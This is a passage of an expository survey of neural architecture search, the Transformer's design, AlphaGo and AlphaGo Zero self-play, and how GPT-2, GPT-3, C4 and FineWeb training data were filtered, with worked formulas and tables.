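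They also looked at 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. This mattered for ENAS. Pham and colleagues reported a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank, but Liu and colleagues got 63.1 with the released code. With their own training setup, Liu and colleagues got 58.6, slightly worse than the retuned LSTM's 58.3.

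Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method, they ran eight searches and also drew eight designs at random from its search space, then trained both groups with the same recipe. They measured the relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

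On CIFAR-10, the designs DARTS found beat the average random design by 0.32%. Across the 40 results, the largest gain was 2.87%, and in 13 the searched designs did worse than the random average. That average should have been easy to beat, since it is a lower bar than the best of a batch of random designs.

Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Because the accuracies were so close, chance had a large effect on which design came first. When the researchers trained 32 designs twice from different random starting weights, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48.

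### What people had already decided

People made some of the design choices themselves, which helps explain these results. In the NASNet work, they fixed how many cells to stack, where to halve the image and how many filters to start with. Zoph and colleagues described the overall layout as "manually predetermined". They also picked the 13 operations on the controller's list because those were common in existing networks. A random draw from that list therefore arranges parts that people had spent years selecting.

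Yang and colleagues tested which of these human decisions mattered most. When they replaced the DARTS operations with a deliberately poor set, including plain convolutions as large as 11 by 11, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people set, had a larger effect than the choice of design, and the training recipe had the largest effect. On CIFAR-10, Cutout, longer training, more filters and a few other techniques together added over three points, while no search method had beaten the average random design by more than 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

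Much of the human work had moved from designing networks to designing search spaces and training recipes. This was still a change, since one search space could be used for many searches. But when a paper credited its accuracy to the search, the accuracy often came from the search space or the training recipe instead.

Random search does less well where designs differ more. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NAS-Bench-101, a collection of networks whose accuracy other researchers had already measured. Even with 2,000 networks to choose from, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.18% for the best design available. A better search method therefore has more to gain in such a space than in the narrow space around DARTS, where there was little improvement left to find.

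### Why the Transformer came from people

In 2017, while some Google researchers were working on NASNet, eight others designed the Transformer for translation. An LSTM reads one word at a time, so a graphics card cannot process all the words of a sentence at once. The Transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), removed this recurrence and connected every word directly to every other.

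The connection is called self-attention. From each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the keys of all the words by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products. A softmax turns the resulting scores into shares, and the output for that word is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

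Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. Attention uses softmax to mix information from different words, just as DARTS used it to mix operations. Each attention layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side. The standard model has eight heads per layer, each with keys of length 64.

People chose the details partly by reasoning and partly by trial. The division by √d came from reasoning. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their 64 products add up to a score with a variance of 64, so a typical score is about 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that a softmax of such large numbers would have tiny gradients. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the scores back to about 1. They tried both learned numbers and fixed sine waves to represent word order. Both worked equally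 well, and they chose the sine waves hoping these would also suit longer sentences.

A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" lists who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first Transformer models, Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention, and Niki Parmar tuned and tested "countless model variants". Each block of the Transformer had a residual connection, taken from ResNet.

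No search at the time could have found the Transformer, because it was not in the search spaces. Zoph and Le's space for language had about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells. The controller could choose between adding and multiplying numbers and among four activation functions, but every cell was recurrent, taking as input the current word and the state left by the previous word. The Transformer's designers removed the recurrence that the search had held fixed.

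The reward also would not have measured training speed, one of the Transformer's main advantages. Zoph and Le trained each language network for 35 passes through a small dataset and scored it by perplexity alone, so a design that trained faster got no higher score. Vaswani and colleagues wanted speed from the start. Their standard model trained in 12 hours on eight graphics cards. The larger one took three and a half days and beat all earlier results on English-to-German translation.

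Once the Transformer was established, few changes to it lasted, whoever proposed them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 modifications with the same code and training recipe and found that most brought no improvement. They suggested that many modifications help only in the setting where their inventors tried them, which would explain why most people still used a design close to the original. A design found by search faces the same problem, since a program selects it for doing well in one particular setting.

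### Where searching helped

The case for architecture search is strongest where people can state exactly what they want. A network for a phone has to be accurate with little computation, and small design changes can upset that balance. The smallest NASNet classified 74.0% of ImageNet's images correctly, compared with 70.6% for MobileNet and 70.9% for ShuffleNet, two hand-designed phone networks that use a similar amount of computation. Later searches such as MnasNet selected for short running time directly. For EfficientNet, another Google design from 2019, a search produced a small network, which people then enlarged by a fixed rule for its depth, width and image size. Researchers have also searched for Transformer designs that suit particular hardware limits. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes one such search, HAT.

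Programs have also improved the Transformer. The first major attempt, the Evolved Transformer of 2019, used evolution to redesign the Transformer's two kinds of block. To save computing, the program stopped training candidates that scored too low early on. Even so, the search ran on 200 of Google's TPU chips and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). That paper's own method, based on DARTS, cost about $1,250 per search and gave slightly better results in three of four comparisons.

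*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave its search program much more freedom. The search space consisted of small computer programs built from basic operations such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum. Self-attention was not on the list, but the search program could assemble it from those operations. Random search fails in a space this open. Of random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% could not train for more than five minutes before they became numerically unstable. *Primer* therefore started the evolution from copies of the Transformer, so human knowledge entered through the starting point instead of the list of operations.

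The program tested about 25,000 candidates, each for 1.1 hours on average. The winner differed from the Transformer in many ways, so the researchers tested the changes one by one. Some did nothing, such as multiplying certain numbers by −1.12. Two gave most of the benefit and were simple enough to add to other people's code. One squared the output of each ReLU, so that max(0, x) became max(0, x)². The other added a small convolution after the network computes the queries, keys and values, to mix information from neighbouring words.

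At 537 million parameters, the new design, also called Primer, matched Google's T5 architecture with 4.2 times less computation. It needed half the computation of a version of T5 that included people's best-known improvements, which is a fairer measure of what the search added. So and colleagues noted that anyone can inflate such ratios by training the older model longer than necessary, and they copied a published training schedule to avoid this. They also found that Primer had no advantage over the improved Transformer in models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

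Primer is better evidence for architecture search than DARTS, because its gains held in different code, on different hardware and with more training data. But it changed details of a design that people had invented.

### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a review of the field, notes that random search still often equals or surpasses more structured methods when the computing budget is fixed.

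The Transformer also remained the usual starting point. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the study by Narang and colleagues with 20 newer modifications and larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications gave an improvement that passed a strict statistical test. One of them failed at 3 billion, where training broke down in all three attempts. Searching with small models saves money, but a design that improves results at one size can fail to train at a larger one.

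The newest searches use language models to propose the designs. In *CliffSearch* (2026), for example, agents evolve new forms of attention from three versions that people wrote. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), agents also define the search space, which people had previously done themselves. Evolution and random search each found the better design on three of the six tasks. The paper attributes this to the many strong designs already in the agents' search space, much as Yang and colleagues had found for spaces defined by people.

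## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, from human games to self-play

Architecture search let programs choose the network, but people still supplied the examples it learned from. The London company DeepMind developed AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from 160,000 games between strong human players, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games it played against itself, a method called self-play. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

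In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves in a game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can examine every continuation. It has to pick out the moves worth examining and judge who is ahead before the game is over.

### How AlphaGo learned from human games

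In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) started with 29.4 million positions from an online Go server. They trained a 13-layer convolutional network, the policy network, to predict the human player's move in each position. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics cards. The network correctly predicted 57.0% of the moves in test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

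People had designed AlphaGo's input, which represented each position as 48 grids of numbers. A few grids just showed where the stones were, but most contained facts that a Go player would work out, such as how many empty points surrounded a group of stones, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a "ladder", a long chain of forced moves, would end in a capture. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on just 12 of the grids, which showed the stones and how recently each had been played. This network predicted human moves almost as well as one of the same size that used all 48 grids (54.7% correct, against 55.4%). But with the smaller input, AlphaGo won only 34% of its games against the version with the full input.

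A copy of the policy network then trained by self-play for a day, playing 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After this training, the copy won over 80% of its games against the original network.

The team also needed a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. When they trained one on the human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. Its error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. There were too few human games to use only one position from each, so the team had its networks play 30 million new games and took a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

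During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations move by move. It judged each position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a fast, crude move predictor played the game to its end. The search worked better when the network trained only to imitate people suggested the moves than when the stronger self-play version did. The researchers thought this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

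### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games, most of the hand-made input and the rollouts:

| Part | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of games | People, then self-play | Self-play only |
| Input | 48 grids, mostly hand-made features | 17 grids: both players' stones in the last eight positions, and whose turn it is |
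| Networks | Separate policy and value networks | One network with two outputs |
| Judging a position | Value network and rollouts | The network alone |

The network's two outputs are p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Its weights start out random, so its first games are random too. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest value of

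Q + k · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the probability the network gave to the move, n is the number of earlier simulations that chose it, and N is the sum of n over all moves in that position. Q is the network's average estimate for the positions reached through the move, and k is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

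Suppose a position has three legal moves, k is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations:

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.218 |
| B | 0.30 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.073 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.091 | 0.201 |

The next simulation follows B. A move with a high P gets visited early, but the second term shrinks with every visit, so Q matters increasingly. If the averages stay the same, the counts after 1,600 simulations will be about 400, 1,120 and 80. Dividing by 1,600 gives the search probabilities, π, which are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The search gives B almost three times the probability of A, although the network had rated A twice as likely as B.

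The program plays the game to the end in this way and records the result z, which is 1 if the player to move in this position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. It then trains the network to lower this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term makes v match the actual result. If v was 0.10 and the player won, the term is 0.9² = 0.81. The second term, a cross-entropy summed over all moves, makes p match π. In the example it is 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if p equalled π. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, as weight decay did in AlexNet.

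Without the last term, the loss for this position is 1.90. If training changes p to 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 and v to 0.20, it falls to 1.55. The next search then starts from better estimates and should find better moves, which the network learns to copy in turn. Even after 40 days of training, the search still added a great deal. The network playing alone had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the network with search. (On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win three games out of four.)

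After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. Only if it won more than 55% of these games did it take over generating the training games. This margin made it less likely that a network would take over by luck.

### Games, days and match results

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, running on four of Google's TPU chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, playing the 4.9 million training games one at a time would take more than nine years, so the team must have run over a thousand at once.

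A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games:

| Version | Human games in training | Match | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 60–0 against top professionals online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |

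AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts, so its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero does not show which of these made it weaker. Silver and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training AlphaGo Zero's network design on human games alone. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the three-day self-play network (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training.

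AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually played some new ones more often. It learned to handle ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early and AlphaGo's input had included them.

### What people still set

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero. This included the rules, such as which moves were legal and how to score a finished game. They chose a scoring system that, unlike human scoring, gives a clear result even when a game stops early. The input had the shape of the board, and the program used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position gives an equivalent one.

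People also designed the network, which they built from residual blocks like those in ResNet. When the AlphaGo Zero team trained four designs on the same self-play games, residual blocks added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A gap of 600 points means roughly 27 wins for every loss. Much of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee therefore came from its better, human-designed architecture.

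People also set the momentum at 0.9, as in AlexNet, and the learning rate, which started at 0.01 and dropped to 0.001 after 400,000 steps and to 0.0001 after 600,000. They chose how many simulations to run per move and how much randomness to add so that the games would vary, and nobody intervened once training started.

DeepMind used an automated method, Bayesian optimisation, to set AlphaGo Zero's search constants, and repeated the process for the larger network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says this method was used for AlphaGo Zero's hyperparameters in general, but the original paper mentions it only for the search.

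### What automatic tuning added

DeepMind had already used Bayesian optimisation throughout AlphaGo's development. Chen, Huang and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) that the team knew fairly well how to tune neural networks but had less experience tuning the search. The team first tried a grid of values, changing one setting at a time and playing 1,000 games for each value. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days on 400 graphics cards.

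Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial, needed only 50 games per trial. A win rate over 50 games has a standard error of about seven percentage points, but the statistical model accounted for this noise and combined results from many trials.

In two rounds before the Lee Sedol match, tuning the search raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. With a tuned formula for dividing up its thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on each move. In the paper's abstract, 66.5% is the win rate after tuning the whole program before the match, but in the detailed results it is the win rate for the time formula. All these gains were measured against nearly identical programs, so they may overstate the benefit against a human opponent.

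The best values were very different from the ones people had found by hand. Many settings depended on one another, so changing them one at a time, or sometimes even two at a time, could not have reached the best combination. Tuning also improved the training data, because AlphaGo produced some of it by playing very fast games. Tuning added between 129 and 300 rating points to each of four versions of the fast player.

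As the value network improved, the optimiser gave it more weight and the rollouts less, which eventually led the team to abandon rollouts. People still had to step in when the optimiser struggled with a formula for balancing the value network and rollouts. Chen and colleagues saw in a plot of the results that all the good settings gave nearly the same balance at move 150. They rewrote the formula around that move, and the tuning worked.

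### Checkers in 1959 and backgammon in the 1990s

Programs generated their own training data long before deep learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program that played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Each player scored positions using a weighted sum of measurements such as mobility. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After three failures, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

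Alpha also learned from search, much as AlphaGo Zero did. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the first score closer to the second. After 28 games, people who tested the program called it a better-than-average player. But Samuel had written the list of 38 measurements himself and knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. His 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, improved how the program learned from recorded games, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

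*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that started from random weights and learned backgammon by playing itself. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. After each move, training shifted TD-Gammon's estimate of the outcome from one position towards its estimate from the next, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. A network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw board, matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games.

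TD-Gammon learned from self-play instead of expert games, but it became much stronger after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encoded expert knowledge. Version 2.1, which trained on 1.5 million games according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

### The Bitter Lesson dispute

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, used Go as one of his main examples. He argued that because computing keeps getting cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, work best in the long run. In his view, building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. In Go, he wrote, efforts to exploit human knowledge "proved irrelevant, or worse" once people applied search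 at scale.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that the human work had only moved to other parts of building a system. People design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image. They also label huge datasets with what they want a system to learn, and choose the network and training method for each problem. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including this work and the energy used, and noted that only very large companies could afford some of the training.

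AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton on knowledge of Go itself. The hand-made features clearly helped AlphaGo in 2016, but AlphaGo Zero was stronger without them a year later. The roughly 1,200 rating points gained from better network design support Brooks, though the work that shifted from Go features to network design also became easier to reuse. Grids showing ladders are no help in chess, whereas AlphaZero, the successor that learned chess and shogi as well as Go, kept AlphaGo Zero's hyperparameters, according to *Learning to Play*. Brooks's objection about labels is weakest in Go, because the rules label every finished game automatically, while people have to supply that judgment in most other tasks.

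### Tasks without a winner

Silver and colleagues wrote that their method suits zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board. Samuel had similarly required a definite goal and known rules in 1959, and pointed out that many economically important problems lack such rules.

If two copies of a language model each summarise the same report, no rule determines which summary won, so there is no outcome z for the loss. A third copy could choose the winner, but if it tends to pick longer summaries, both writers will learn to write longer ones. In Go, a network that misjudges positions eventually loses games, but here no final score will correct the mistake. *SPADE* (2026) lists further difficulties with language models, including sparse rewards and an "environment" of open-ended language, where a program cannot compute the consequences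 of each move as it can on a board.

Self-play for language models has therefore developed mainly in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, according to the survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026). Another approach is to return to games and hope the skills transfer. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a large collection of generated two-player games. Its average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 when it learned from a larger model's self-play, and to 64.9 after its own self-play. The skills did transfer, but most of the gain came from the larger model.

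Some researchers have tried to do without a checker. In *G-Zero* (2026), one model looks for another's weak points and writes hints, and the other learns from these hints using only feedback from within the system. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes how, in this kind of training, a model's ideas can drift and its output can become less varied. Its method, R-Few, counters both problems by bringing back a small amount of human supervision.

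## GPT-3's training text, and how models took over the filtering

AlphaGo Zero generated its own training games, but language models learned from text that people had written, and developers had to decide which text to use. In 2019, OpenAI relied on Reddit users' votes to choose text for GPT-2. A year later, for GPT-3, it trained a small classifier to find web pages that resembled text its researchers had picked. By 2024, developers were using a large language model to grade pages according to written instructions, and models were also starting to rewrite the pages.

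### WebText and the votes of Reddit users

Researchers had trained most earlier language models on a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia articles or novels. Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted more varied text for GPT-2, the model they described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007, but much of its text was unintelligible, and paying people to sort through it would have been extremely expensive.

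The GPT-2 team used Reddit users' votes to choose web pages. Users post links on the site and vote on one another's posts, which gives each post a score called karma. The team collected every page outside Reddit whose link had earned at least 3 karma, taking this as a sign that other users had found it interesting, educational or funny. This gave 45 million links. After the team removed duplicates and cleaned up the text, its dataset, called WebText, held about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. The team left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

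OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described these as pages that humans had curated or filtered. But the voters, unlike ImageNet's paid workers, had no instructions and did not know they were choosing training data. They were also an unusual group. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In a public reconstruction of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* contributed the most.

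### GPT-3's sources and mixing weights

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and needed far more text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) went back to Common Crawl and downloaded 41 monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019, totalling 45 terabytes of compressed text. Filtering and removing near-duplicates left 570 gigabytes, little more than 1%. The researchers then added a larger version of WebText, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia.

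They also decided how often training would draw on each source. The table counts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The third column gives the share each source would have had if the researchers had simply mixed everything together:

| Source | Tokens | Share by size | Weight they set | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
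| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Common Crawl had a weight of 60%, so it supplied 180 billion of them, or 44% of the 410 billion it had available. The published figures are not all consistent, since WebText2's weight of 22% implies about 3.5 passes through that dataset, not the 2.9 reported. Brown and colleagues explained that they drew more often on "datasets we view as higher-quality" and accepted a little overfitting in return.

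The GPT-3 team tried to remove any training text that also appeared in the tests it planned to use, but a bug left some of it in. By the time anyone noticed, training the model again would have cost too much, so the team estimated how much the remaining overlap affected each test score.

### A small classifier with a random rule

The Common Crawl filter was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It turned the words on a page into a list of numbers and converted their weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. It was trained with text from WebText, Wikipedia and books as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as negative examples. A score near 1 meant that a page resembled the chosen sources more than it resembled an ordinary web page.

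The researchers did not simply keep every page above a certain score. For each page, a program drew a random number and kept the page if

random number > 1 − score

The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The documentation of NumPy, a software library for numerical work, gives its density as a / (x + 1)^(a + 1). The chance that a draw exceeds some value t is therefore (1 + t)^(−a). Brown and colleagues set a to 9, which gives

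chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−9)

A page that scores 0.9 is kept if a random number is above 0.1, which has a chance of 1.1^(−9), or 42%. A page that scores 0.1 is kept if the number is above 0.9, which has a chance of 1.9^(−9), or 0.3%. The researchers wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike anything in their chosen sources. Because poor pages are so common, this rule can let in many of them. From a crawl with 10,000 pages that score 0.9 and 990,000 that score 0.1, it would keep about 4,240 of the first group and 3,070 of the second.

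*The Pile* (2021), an open collection of text, used the same rule and reports that it kept 59% of pages with *a* set to 1, 24% at 3 and 6% at 9. The final collection used 3 because that gave roughly the amount of text needed.

So in 2020 a trained model was already selecting most of GPT-3's data. The classifier had learned to recognize good pages from examples, without written criteria. But people had picked those examples, which included WebText, so the preferences of Reddit users influenced which pages from the rest of the web were included.

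Gururangan and colleagues tested which writing this filter scored highly. OpenAI had not released it, so they rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Where local home values were twice as high, for example, scores were one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

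The scores also had little to do with other standards of quality, because a page only had to read like the chosen sources to score well. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same, since false news stories often read like those sources. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

### What hand-written rules removed from C4

Other developers filtered Common Crawl with fixed rules instead. Google built C4, the dataset behind its T5 models, from the April 2019 snapshot. The rules deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped any page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

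Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recreated C4 with and without the word list:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens. The documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

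Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and some were about same-sex marriage.

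The list also removed pages in some dialects more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The program's labels are rough because web pages differ from tweets, but labelling errors would more likely shrink such a large gap than create it. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists of this kind.

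The rule and the classifier both failed because they measured something easy to compute instead of the quality their designers wanted. The rule checked for listed words, and the classifier checked for resemblance to Wikipedia.

### How the FineWeb team tested its rules

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at Hugging Face built an open dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They judged each filtering rule by training small models with and without it. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and differed only in their data, and the team averaged the scores of two models per version. They trained over 70 models in all, which took about 80,000 hours on H100 graphics cards.

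Some results contradicted what the team had expected, most clearly for duplicates. To find near-copies, its program computed 112 fingerprints of each page, in 14 groups of 8, and treated two pages as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any group matched. If s is the share of short phrases that two pages have in common, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that two pages are matched as duplicates is 5% if they share half their phrases, 77% if they share three quarters and nearly 100% if they share nine tenths. The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, which eliminated up to 90% of the pages in the oldest ones. Models trained on the result hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of pages the team kept made a worse model than the 90% it removed. The kept pages had more adverts and meaningless lists of keywords. One likely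 reason is that good pages stay online and turn up again in later snapshots, so the pages found only in an old snapshot are often poor. The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, and the models' scores rose.

It also tested C4's rules one at a time. The punctuation rule helped most but removed about 30% of the text, so the researchers replaced it with a milder rule that drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. They found this cut-off by comparing graphs of good and bad data. More than 50 such measurements led to 16 candidate rules, and they kept three. The finished dataset, FineWeb, had 15 trillion tokens.

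### FineWeb-Edu and its grading prompt

The same team then had a language model judge the pages. Meta had used this technique for Llama 3 and Microsoft for Phi-3, but neither had released the data. Penedo and colleagues gave Llama 3 a random sample of 460,000 pages and a prompt, a set of written instructions, that asked how useful each page would be for teaching. The page earned up to five points, one at a time:

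| Points | What the page has to offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts |
| 2 | Elements of education, but superficial or badly organised |
| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, in coherent writing |
| 4 | Something like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material for primary or grade school |

The model had to justify its total in up to 100 words before giving it. The researchers tried several formats and found that adding up points worked better than asking for a single rating. They emphasised school-level knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

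Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have taken too much computing, so the team used its grades to train a much smaller classifier. An existing model turned each page into a list of numbers, and the team trained a linear formula to predict the grade from them. They used 410,000 graded pages for training and the other 50,000 for testing. The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% in deciding whether a page deserved at least 3 points. F1 takes into account both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages. Running the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 cards, less than a tenth of what the team's experiments had used.

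For comparison, *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $46 million to have Google's low-cost Gemini Flash grade all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed the filter. At the same price per token, grading all of FineWeb would cost over $500 million.

Penedo and colleagues set the pass mark at 3 after training models on data selected with different pass marks. They then trained one model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and another on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. With FineWeb-Edu, the score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science. The MMLU gain is larger than it looks, because guessing among the four options for each question would score 25%.

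These tests suit the filter well, since its prompt asks for the kind of text that helps with school questions. The team also measured how well each model predicted other kinds of text, using perplexity, where lower is better:

| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
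| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu model was better on academic text and worse on casual writing. Its performance dropped most on African American English, the dialect that C4's word list had also affected most. Few tweets resemble a textbook chapter, so a filter that selects for that kind of text removes most of the writing from which a model could learn how people talk online, even though the grading prompt mentions no dialect and bans no words.

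### How far the grades can be trusted

Developers still use this method. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu prompt for other languages, adding only information about the language. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of open French and English models, uses a classifier trained on model-written labels to help decide which pages to keep and how often to use them. GPT-3's developers had relied on their own judgment to decide how often to use each source.

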